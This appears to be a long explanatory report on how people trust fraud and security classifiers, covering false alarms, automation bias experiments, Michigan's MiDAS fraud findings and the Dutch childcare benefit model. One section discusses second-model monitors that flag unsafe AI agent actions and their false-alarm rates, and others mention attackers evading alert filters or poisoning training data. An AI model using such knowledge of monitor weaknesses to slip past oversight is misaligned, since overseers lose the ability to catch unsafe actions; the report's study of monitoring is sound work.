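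Judging by the medians, the second group didn't miss more attacks than the first, but judging by the means, it may have. It escalated an average of 69% of true alarms, against 78% in the first group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but each person in the second group saw only seven true alarms, so a single mistake lowered that person's rate by 14 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have overlooked a moderate decline. Everyone finished within an hour, so the experiment also had little chance of detecting tiredness. The groups reported similar workload and frustration. These results don't support Axelsson's guess that a security officer would soon ignore a detector whose alarms were half false, although an hour in a computer lab is a weak test of what happens in a job.

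### When real threats are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even with no alarm to distrust. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock studied it in 2018 with phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. According to Layman and Roden, that study found that people got worse at spotting malicious emails as the share of malicious emails fell, along a logarithmic curve, and that the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. That may be why detection did not clearly suffer in Layman and Roden's own experiment when 86% of the alarms were false.

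An ideal observer would also show part of this effect. If only 1% of emails are malicious, the odds are 99 to 1 against any particular one being malicious, and someone who minds both kinds of mistake equally should demand strong evidence before reporting it, even though they will then miss more attacks. In security, the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false report, the ideal threshold is the same as it would be if half of all emails were malicious and both mistakes were equally harmful. Someone who still raises their threshold is accounting for how rare attacks are but not for how much harm a miss does.

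When real threats are rare, people get less practice at spotting them, which may also reduce their skill. Layman and Roden describe an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people judged simulated intrusion alarms. One group trained on a set with 52% real threats and another on a set with 12%. On the same later test, the 52% group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. A change in how readily people reported threats would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the 52% group had become better at telling threats from harmless events.

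For a bank, this matters most when checking payments that didn't trigger an alarm. An investigator who works through alarms with a PPV of 8.3% sees a fraud in about one of every twelve cases, while a colleague who spot-checks payments without alarms sees one in every 9,900. If the phishing result carries over, the colleague will probably miss some of those few frauds.

### The alarm at Target

The best-known real case of an ignored alarm is the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. According to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), Target had installed a malware detector costing 1.6 million dollars a few months before the attack. It detected the attackers' software and raised an alarm. Staff at Target's security centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could also have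 deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

Alahmadi and colleagues say the alarm might have met with scepticism, but they do not go so far as to blame the incident on the cry-wolf effect. They add that switching off automatic deletion was not unusual, because most security centres have seen too many false alarms to let a detector interrupt the business without supervision.

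It is hard to defend ignoring this alarm as a rational response to earlier false ones. If a check costs 500 dollars and a breach costs ten million, checking is worthwhile even when only one alarm in 20,000 is real, and colleagues had already looked at this one and passed it on. Overload is a better excuse, but judging it would require knowing how many equally serious alarms reached Minneapolis that week. Without that number, we can learn very little from the breach about why people ignore alarms, although it does show how much ignoring one can cost.

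### False positives that are not quite false

Alahmadi and colleagues mainly studied ordinary days in security operations centres. They surveyed 20 people who work in these centres, then interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming and four did not. One lead analyst told interviewers that 99% of their centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

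When the interviewers asked what a false positive was, several analysts distinguished a false alarm, where nothing relevant has happened, from what one of them called a benign trigger, where the detector's condition is met but there is a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of the programming language Java goes off constantly at companies that have chosen to keep running old software. Another company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

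Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of benign triggers and is therefore a poor measure of how well the tools work. They base this on what a small group of analysts said, mostly in Britain and mostly at security firms, rather than on a count of alarms. Whether an alarm is a benign trigger or a false alarm also depends on what it is supposed to mean. If the rule is meant to find old Java, the alarm is correct, but an intent classifier that raises an alarm about a furniture sale is wrong even if the words match exactly.

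The distinction may explain a finding that surprised researchers. Kokulu and colleagues had earlier interviewed 18 members of security centres, who did not regard false positives as a serious problem. They did complain about the volume of unsorted alerts, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*. If analysts don't count benign triggers as false positives, these findings are consistent, because the tools work as configured but still produce far too many alerts.

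Yang and colleagues then counted the alerts at a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, where the network monitor produced 115 million between 2018 and 2022. For the last two and a half years of that period, the researchers and two of the centre's analysts sorted the alerts by cause. At least 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% came from real attacks that failed, such as attempts to guess passwords. They could not explain another 24%, and about 0.01% came from attacks that succeeded.

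Over a third of the benign triggers were logging failures, which had nothing to do with anyone's intentions. Slightly more came from outside security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences. These tests are the hardest cases for an intent classifier because a hired tester, like the teenager who borrows a parent's card, may differ from a thief only in having permission.

About one in 10,000 of these alerts were true if only successful break-ins count. If failed attacks count as well, more than one in four were true, since whoever was guessing passwords meant harm. The classifier can judge intent correctly even when an alert needs no action because the attack has already failed. An analyst who clicks past such alerts may trust the detector completely. Studies that count ignored alerts as distrust will therefore underestimate analysts' trust, and managers who count every unneeded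 alert as an error will underestimate the classifier's accuracy.

The centre couldn't assume that an absence of alerts meant an absence of attacks either. Of the eleven successful attacks in the period, four produced no network alerts, and the centre learned of them from account owners or other sources.

### More alarms than anyone can read

Most alerts at a centre like the one in Illinois go unread because there are too many of them, regardless of what the staff think of the detector or how tired they are. The centre had nine staff and between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. If each alert took 15.6 seconds, the average for the faster group in Layman and Roden's experiment, the quietest days would need 104 hours of work and the busiest about 580. Nine people on eight-hour shifts have 72 hours. Since 2020 the centre has relied on software that blocks some attackers without human involvement.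 On the day an internal account was caught mining cryptocurrency, only one of 24,921 alerts pointed to the culprit.

Research on alarm fatigue often fails to make this distinction. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines alert fatigue with three quantities: the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious, the share of alerts that get no decision, and the fall in the analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. A centre has alert fatigue if any of these exceeds what it will tolerate. An understaffed team can therefore meet the definition by leaving too many alerts undecided, even if its analysts are rested.

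Only the last quantity comes close to what people ordinarily call tiredness, and it has the weakest evidence. Ndichu and colleagues support it with analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports, not measurements of accuracy over a shift. Only 9 of the 87 core studies in their survey used alerts from a real security centre or tested a system in operation. Most of the rest used public benchmarks, which usually don't record what an analyst decided. Measuring tiredness properly would require giving analysts comparable alerts early and late in a shift, including some with known answers without telling them which, while keeping the PPV and queue length constant.

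Overload is easier to fix, because a centre can reduce the number of alerts without changing anyone's attitude. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined which features of hand-written detection rules create unnecessary work. The three that stood out were relying on an indirect sign of an attack, repeating the alert every time the same event recurs, and failing to distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. Rules that match a general characteristic in the hope of catching more attacks also added a lot of work. A security centre that applied the resulting design principles reduced its workload without losing coverage.

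Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, a learned filter that groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It cut analysts' workload by about 90% in its evaluation. But such filters learn from analysts' past decisions, so if tired analysts dismissed real attacks last year, the filter may learn to hide similar attacks from them this year. An attacker could also design an attack to resemble the alerts that a filter suppresses. The survey found that researchers seldom test alert filters against attackers who try this.

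### Alarms about AI agents

Some companies now monitor AI agents in a similar way, using a second model that reads a record of what the agent did and raises an alarm if it looks unsafe. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined four pairings of a monitor with a set of test cases. Depending on the pairing, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false, and overall 239 out of 510 were. This false-alarm rate is close to that in the easier condition of Layman and Roden's experiment, and far lower than most security centres could expect.

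The number is less informative about the monitors than it seems, because a false-alarm share depends on how many of the test cases are unsafe and how difficult the safe ones are. On a larger set of cases, Yan and colleagues found that only 638 of 4,054 alarms were false, or 16%. Two monitors appeared in both parts of the study. From the first part to the second, the false-alarm share of one fell from 45% to 9%, and that of the other fell from 58% to 26%. A share measured on one set of cases therefore doesn't carry over to another, and still less to everyday use.

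In everyday use it would probably be much higher, because test sets contain many unsafe cases and most of what a working agent does is harmless. Suppose that half of the cases in a test are unsafe and half of the monitor's alarms are false. If only one case in a hundred is unsafe in practice, and the monitor's hit rate and false positive rate stay the same, 99% of its alarms will be false. The person reviewing them would then be in the conditions where Sawyer and Hancock saw detection suffer. Yan and colleagues worry that false alarms will erode reviewers' trust, but they tested no reviewers, and their evidence for that worry comes from older research on other kinds of alarm. (Approval prompts in coding tools, which ask a person before an agent acts, can produce a similar stream of needless interruptions.)

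In the four pairings, skipping the alarms that the monitor scored as least risky would hardly have helped a reviewer who was short of time. Of the 104 alarms with the lowest risk scores, 50 were false, about the same proportion as among all the alarms. Yan and colleagues trained a separate program to pick out likely false alarms, using a small number of cases that people had already verified as safe, and 65 of its top 104 picks were false alarms. The other 39 were genuine, so a reviewer could use the list to decide what to read first but could not safely dismiss the alarms on it unread.

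## When do people follow a classifier that is wrong?

People sometimes follow a machine that is wrong, even when the evidence against it is on the same screen. Researchers call this automation bias and divide it into two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong alarm or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, an investigator might block an honest customer's card without opening the travel booking that explains the payment. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

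As with miscalibration, following a wrong output counts as bias only if the person could have found out better at a reasonable cost.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both errors in the 1990s, mostly with flight simulations. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

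| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

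They relied on the aid even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they would have scored as slightly distrustful on a questionnaire. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and markers tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

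The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than students who didn't on the 88 events it handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If their habits had stayed the same, the aid would have lowered their total score once it was wrong about more than roughly one event in five. Nobody in the simulator was trying to make it wrong more often, but a thief who learns which payments score low can send more of them. A classifier that helps investigators this year may therefore do harm next year, even if the investigators behave as before.

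### A second person, and having to answer for mistakes

Banks and security centres often add a second reviewer as a safeguard. Skitka tested a similar safeguard with 144 students, all of whom had the aid. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch for events and did two-digit multiplications to simulate a co-pilot's other duties.

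Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either number. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so pairs would have missed about 0.6 events instead of nearly two. Perhaps both students relied on the aid to notice events, or each relied on the other, or the co-pilot was busy with the sums. Two investigators who see the same score before they open a file may be no more independent than these students were.

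Skitka also tried to make the students check the instructions. Some learned in training that they must verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure had a detectable effect. Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The explanation did not reduce omission errors.

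The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that holding some of them accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Being held accountable in the study may have had little effect on the pilots because they already answer for their mistakes at work.

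The effect of accountability on a fraud team also depends on which mistakes people have to answer for. If managers hear about every missed theft but seldom about a wrongly blocked customer, more accountability could lead staff to make more commission errors by acting on the classifier's wrong flags.

### Failing to look

People follow a wrong instruction either because they never look at the contrary evidence or because they look at it and still believe the machine. Skitka tried to separate these two causes by giving 70 students an imaginary emergency in which a flight computer reported that one engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how often the computer and the gauges were right.

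On average, participants favoured neither source and mostly followed whichever was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges, since people who see both pieces of information weigh them sensibly. That conclusion is reasonable, but the imaginary emergency was an easy test because participants were told how reliable each source was. Investigators are rarely told how reliable a piece of evidence is, such as a travel booking.

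*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed two decades of such experiments. Complacency here means monitoring an automated system so poorly that its faults go unnoticed. Researchers had usually treated complacency separately from automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that both come from how people allocate attention.

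Their account is roughly that someone with several tasks can't watch them all, and the one handled by a machine that is usually right is the safest to neglect, so they shift their attention to the others. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the neglect seems justified and grows, and a later decline in the machine's accuracy becomes harder to notice. When the machine does fail, the person either misses the fault or accepts the bad advice. This would explain why complacency appears mainly when people have other work to do, and why experts show it as well as beginners.

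Parasuraman and Manzey add that people sometimes look at contrary evidence without taking it in. So a log of which screens an investigator opened is not proof that the investigator checked anything.

### When looking less is sensible

Behavior described as "complacency" is often reasonable, because it makes sense to check a reliable machine less than an unreliable one. The investigator who never phones about ordinary payments the classifier hasn't flagged misses ten frauds in every 100,000 payments, but is still right not to phone. Missed faults alone therefore can't show that someone was checking too little.

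To show that people watch a machine too little, a researcher has to work out how much watching would have been right. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, describe early attempts that used a theorem from signal processing, which gives how often someone must sample a signal to avoid losing information about it. Another approach is to assign a penalty to each way of dividing attention and find the one with the lowest penalty. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of the tasks is automated. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. A more reliable machine therefore doesn't always need less watching, and researchers have to calculate the right amount for each job.

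Skitka's first experiment allows a cruder test. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the six critical events and followed the moving target about as well as students with it, so watching the gauges did not measurably worsen their tracking. If students with the aid had watched the gauges less in order to do something more useful, they should have tracked the target better, but their tracking was not significantly better. They also reported just as much effort. They did respond better to the 88 ordinary events, but the aid's announcements would have helped them do that even if they had kept watching. These results are fairly good evidence that students with the aid paid too little attention to the gauges.

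A bank could look for the same signs. If investigators skip small payments that raised no alarm and use the time to work through more alarms, they are probably allocating their attention well. But by the earlier calculation, a payment without an alarm is worth a 5-dollar check if it exceeds about 49,500 dollars. An investigator who never opens these large payments is no longer considering how much money is at risk. The bank could also add a few known frauds to the payments without alarms and give the same files to colleagues who can't see the scores. If the colleagues find many more of the frauds, the investigators missed them because there was no alarm.

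### Machines that accuse people of lying

Following an intent classifier that is wrong can mean accusing an innocent person, which most people are reluctant to do. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a machine's verdict would overcome that reluctance.

The researchers first asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader later believed the false one. They removed unsuitable statements and trained a classifier on the remaining 1,536. It flagged 81% of the lies but also 47% of the true statements, and was right 67% of the time overall.

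Another 2,040 people acted as judges. Each read one statement and decided whether it was a lie, earning £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers divided them into four groups of 510. One group had no classifier, and another saw its verdict automatically. Judges in the other two groups could request the verdict for £0.05. In one of these groups, the researchers refused and refunded every request to see how people who wanted a verdict behaved without one.

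The published percentages give these numbers of accusations:

| Group of 510 judges | Accusations | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict on request, always refused | 118 | 55 | 63 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Verdict on request | 162 | 83 | 79 |

Without a classifier, judges accused only 19% of the writers, although they knew that half the statements were lies, and they were no better than chance at picking the liars. Showing everyone the classifier's verdict raised the accusation rate to 30%, and nearly all the extra accusations were correct. Letting judges choose whether to see the verdict raised the rate to 32%, but about a third of the extra accusations were wrong.

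Just under a third of judges asked for the classifier's verdict when they could. Those who did tended to think the classifier was better than an average person or than themselves, and to expect it to make few false accusations. Judges who said they would feel guiltier about a false accusation were no more or less likely to ask. This is slight evidence against the idea that people use such a classifier to shift the blame, although people don't always report guilt accurately.

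Judges who paid for the classifier's verdict usually followed it. They made an accusation after 85% of "lie" verdicts and accepted 94% of "truth" verdicts. Judges who saw the verdict without asking for it accepted 87% of "truth" verdicts but made an accusation after only 40% of "lie" verdicts.

von Schenk and colleagues point out that judges who paid for a verdict may have followed it more often than judges who saw it automatically because of who chooses to ask, rather than because asking makes people obey. Suppose 31% of the judges who saw the verdict automatically would have paid for it, and behaved just like those who did pay. Then the other 69% must have accused about 20% of writers after a "lie" verdict and about 16% after a "truth" verdict. Judges who chose not to ask accused 20% without seeing a verdict. On that assumption, most people largely ignored the classifier and a minority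 followed it almost every time. Paying may also have committed people to the verdict, and the experiment can't rule that out because the price never varied.

The minority who followed the classifier were not biased if they only wanted to earn the £0.50 bonus. The classifier was right 67% of the time and unaided judges 46%, so these judges should have followed every verdict, including the wrong ones. Judges who also cared about the writer had a reason not to follow every accusation, because 37% of the classifier's accusations were false.

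More of the classifier's accusations would be false outside the laboratory, where lies are rarer. If one statement in twenty were a lie, and the classifier's hit rate and false positive rate stayed the same, only about 8% of its accusations would be true. Someone who still accused 85% of the people it flagged would nearly always be wrong. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that much over-reliance is this kind of base-rate neglect, in which people treat the classifier's hit rate as the probability that a flagged case is harmful. They propose an interface that asks for the user's own estimate first and then calculates the combined probability, but so far they have only a prototype. Participants in the lie-detection experiment never faced a lower base rate, so it is not known whether people would become more cautious. The writers were also weak opponents for the classifier, because they were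 trying to convince a human reader and had no chance to learn which features the classifier used.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

The best-documented case of an organisation acting on such verdicts thousands of times is MiDAS, which was not a learned classifier. The unemployment agency in the American state of Michigan introduced the program in about 2013 to look for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the agency itself supplied the program's rules, which it called logic trees.

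When the program found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. The discrepancy counted as deliberate fraud under the rules if they missed the deadline, or if they ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not given false information on purpose. The program could not determine what anyone had intended. After a finding of fraud, it demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could later seize tax refunds and wages.

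The lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, had stopped collecting benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. She says she didn't know it was there, though she admitted deleting emails from the agency because she was no longer claiming. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases and then reviewed the findings. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for cases that had not gone to appeal.

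| | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Passed on to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,100 wrong findings out of 62,784, or 70%. The number of people wrongly accused is less certain, because some of the 49,910 people involved had more than one case. The often-quoted 93% error rate, which appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

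According to the agency, claimants in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The program often detected a real problem with the payment but had no basis for classifying it as intentional.

### What the investigators could have known

The 44% reversal rate for findings that went through an investigator can't safely be read as evidence of automation bias, or as a success for human review, even though the rate for the program alone was almost twice as high. The agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud finding, so the figures don't show how many of the program's mistakes investigators caught. The two sets of cases may also have differed from the start. In addition, staff who made fraud findings applied the same logic trees as the program, so a caseworker who followed the agency's rules would treat an unanswered questionnaire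 as fraud, however carefully they read the file.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversing 6,872 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. In 72% of these, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. For example, someone might earn 1,300 dollars a week for five weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer would report 6,500 dollars for the quarter, which averages to 500 dollars for each of the 13 weeks, so the claimant would appear to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

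An investigator could have noticed that a quarterly total doesn't show which weeks someone worked, but proving which weeks they worked required weekly figures from the employer, and the agency found that employers often didn't supply them. In another 15% of the reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information arrived after the original decision. Only the 5% with no overpayment look like mistakes that a closer reading of the file might have caught, and even some of those may have depended on records that nobody had at the time.

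Staff were also under pressure from above. A consulting firm had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to make fraud findings because they thought the punishment too harsh. It suggested removing some of the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. The firm wanted an examiner to review the program's recommendations, but the examiner would need a manager's approval only to disagree with them. The staff's reluctance resembles that of the judges who accused only 19% of writers when deciding on their own. In Michigan, that reluctance may have been protecting people, but the agency's advisers treated it as a fault to correct.

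Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The supervisors who ran the system won on appeal because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

### A learned model in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score requests for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials weren't told why an application had scored high. They could ask parents for documents, but they couldn't check how the model had produced the score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, and that this was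 unlawful and discriminatory.

Tens of thousands of parents suffered in the wider scandal, and many had to repay large sums after small errors in their paperwork. The model didn't cause all of these cases. Many parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also criticised the harshness of the law and the courts that upheld it. The total therefore can't serve as the model's error count in the way that Michigan's reversed findings can for MiDAS.

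Michigan caseworkers could see the grounds for suspicion, which were often worthless, but the rules required a finding of fraud. Dutch officials were free to conclude that an application was in order, but they didn't know why it was suspected. If the score was high because the applicant was foreign, they couldn't learn that from a payslip or childcare invoice. An official who knows only that a file is high-risk may also read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as a sign of fraud. That would be automation bias, but the inquiries weren't designed to measure it.

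### What else makes people agree with a machine

When a bank investigator confirms a false alarm, the cause may be automation bias, meaning the investigator accepted the score without looking at the evidence. But the investigator may also have had two hundred other cases waiting, a file with nothing in it that could clear the customer, or a manager who questions every dismissed alarm. The bank's records can't show which of these was the reason, just as they can't show why an investigator ignored an alarm.

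The bank could test whether the machine's verdict causes the mistakes by giving a random sample of files to comparable investigators without the score or the alarm. If they clear many more of the innocent customers, the verdict was misleading their colleagues, as it misled Skitka's students. If they make the same mistakes, the cause is the file, the time available or the rules. The bank could find out which by giving some investigators more time, others a fuller file and others permission to disagree without a manager's approval. In Michigan, hiding the program's verdict would probably have changed little, because the staff would still have had the same quarterly wages and the same logic trees.

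Workload is the hardest cause to separate from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people fail to check a reliable machine because other tasks compete for their attention, so a heavy workload can itself produce the bias. An investigator who checks every alarm on a quiet morning may accept the classifier's score without checking it on a busy afternoon. A bank that tested its staff only on quiet mornings would miss this bias.

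## Do people trust learned classifiers differently from fixed rules?

Michigan's fraud program applied written rules, while the Dutch risk model learned from past applications. Both harmed innocent people, but the agencies differed in too many other ways for these cases to show which kind of system people trust more. Security teams offer a better comparison because many use both kinds on the same networks.

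Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 about tools that separate attacks from harmless activity. Seven were managers and only two were analysts. The others were engineers, researchers, developers and a penetration tester, who breaks into systems to find weaknesses. Ten of the 18 used both rules and machine learning, four used only rules, and four used only machine learning.

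### Five properties of a tool

The practitioners judged tools on five properties. Effectiveness is how well a tool sorts cases when nobody is trying to fool it. Usability is how easily people can set it up, understand its output and act on it. Efficiency is how little time, labour, data and computing it needs. Adaptability is how easily it adjusts to a new network or a new threat. Robustness is how well it withstands deliberate attack.

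| Number of practitioners who mentioned it | As a reason for choosing a tool | As a strength / weakness of learned tools | As a strength / weakness of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 10 | 15 / 17 | 9 / 9 |
| Usability | 10 | 4 / 13 | 7 / 2 |
| Efficiency | 9 | 6 / 9 | 4 / 3 |
| Adaptability | 5 | 6 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| Robustness | 4 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 5 |

Many interviewees named both a strength and a weakness of the same kind of tool. Eighteen interviews can't establish how common a view is, and Mink and colleagues don't try to generalise from them, but the interviews show what people have in mind when they say they trust a rule or a model.

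Practitioners valued learned classifiers for finding patterns nobody could write down. One researcher described a thief who logs in with a stolen password but clicks and swipes differently from the account's owner. Rules did better when an attack left a sign that was easy to describe, such as a tampered file header, and the practitioners thought much of security work involved such attacks.

Opinions on whether learned classifiers were more efficient than rules depended on which resource people considered. An analyst said that writing rules by hand had become unworkable now that a network produces terabytes of data and hundreds of thousands of alerts a day. But a learned classifier needs data and computing power. One manager's team had spent a couple of years building the systems to collect the data, and a developer at a small company couldn't afford to train a large model.

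### Why false positives cost a tool its place

Practitioners said that they or their customers would drop a tool that produced too many false positives, but they did not say this about misses. This puts learned classifiers at a disadvantage, because practitioners saw them as more prone to false positives. An expert can write a rule that matches little except its target, whereas a classifier has to generalise. One researcher said that forcing a classifier's false positive rate very low often means losing many true alarms.

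They gave two reasons for tolerating misses. One was that another tool might catch what the first missed, which is sensible as long as the tools miss different attacks. The other was that all tools fail sometimes and an attacker only has to get in once, so a difference in hit rates hardly matters. That is true only of very persistent attackers. Over ten independent attempts, a detector with a 90% hit rate will miss at least one 65% of the time, but one with a 99% hit rate will do so only about 10% of the time. The attacker would need hundreds of attempts to make the two detectors nearly equivalent.

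A simpler explanation is that staff judge a tool mainly by its false positives because they may never hear about its misses. A team that judged tools this way would have kept the earlier classifier, even though its misses rose fivefold after fraudsters adapted.

People may worry more about misses when they hand over the analysis as well as the detection. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most valued these models for routine work such as writing reports but rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. They worried less about false positives than about colleagues relying too much on a model and missing an attack. However, the interviewers asked everyone to assess five risks, including over-reliance, so the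 topic would have come up anyway.

### How long rules and models last

One manager with 25 years' experience estimated that even the best people's rules last only 30 to 90 days before they need replacing, while a learned model lasts at least 90 days and perhaps as long as six months. The manager also said that rules require an "army of analysts". If this one person's estimates are right, a team with 1,000 such rules would have to replace between 11 and 33 of them every day, while a single model would need retraining two to four times a year.

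Rules are quicker to fix, though. An analyst can add a condition to a rule that flags the wrong thing, but correcting a model usually means collecting many examples of the case it got wrong and retraining it. The manager spoke of needing 1,000 samples, and a new kind of attack may not have produced that many yet. One researcher therefore wrote a quick rule to stop a new attack, then worked on a lasting solution.

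Only four people gave robustness as a reason for choosing a tool, which is surprising, since rules and models both go out of date partly because attackers change their methods. Perhaps practitioners treat attackers as a maintenance problem. Someone who expects to replace a rule within 90 days has already allowed for attackers getting round it, and may count that as adaptability rather than robustness.

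Practitioners who did discuss attacks thought rules were easier to evade. An attacker can send a lot of traffic, see what gets through and work out the rule. Evading a learned classifier seemed to need more expertise, but attackers can poison one by slipping misleading examples into its training data. Practitioners worried less about poisoning with rules, because an analyst writes them by hand.

Ordinary people may also respond differently to fixed rules and learned classifiers. In a master's thesis on automated decisions, Gao (2022) found that people tried to game a system when they thought it followed rules, but used it as intended when they thought it relied on machine learning. This is weak evidence about fraudsters, who have much more to gain. If fraudsters behave the same way, a rule will lose accuracy faster than a model that starts out equally accurate, so people should check the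 rule's record more often.

### Reading a rule and checking a record

People can judge a fixed rule by how it works, which Lee and See call its process, but they must judge a learned model mostly by how well it has performed. An engineer told Mink and colleagues that it is easier to trace a flag back to the condition that caused it when the flag comes from a rule. A manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what.

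It helps to be able to read a rule, even when its alarms are no more reliable than a model's. Suppose a rule and a learned classifier each have a PPV of 8.3%, and an investigator notices that the delivery address changed an hour before the purchase. As before, such changes are ten times as common in fraud. If the rule's only condition is a recent change of address, the investigator knows that the 8.3% already accounts for the change. With the learned classifier, the probability of fraud could be anywhere from 8.3% to about 47%, depending on how much the classifier has already taken the change into account. Blocking a payment at the checkout is worthwhile only above 20%, so the investigator wouldn't know whether to block this one.

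This benefit disappears if nobody understands the rule. Large rule sets are hard to follow, and the person reading a rule often didn't write it. One manager said that when an alert puzzles analysts, they immediately look for the rule's author to ask what the rule means. For those analysts, the rule is about as opaque as a model, except that they can ask a colleague to explain it.

People who trust a rule because they have read it may know exactly what it does and still be wrong about its PPV, the share of its alarms that are right. Anyone can see why a rule that looks for the words "drop table" goes off, but they need its record to know how many of its alarms are false, such as those set off by text about furniture. One researcher checked new rules for false positives by running them on historical data, and said that checking a model was "basically the same process". For both rules and models,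 a check against old data can't show how attackers will respond once the tool is in use.

The two grounds for trust therefore differ in degree. A short rule that an analyst wrote last week is much easier to judge by its process than a learned model. When a long rule was written three years ago by a former colleague, people may have only its record to judge it by.

### Using both together

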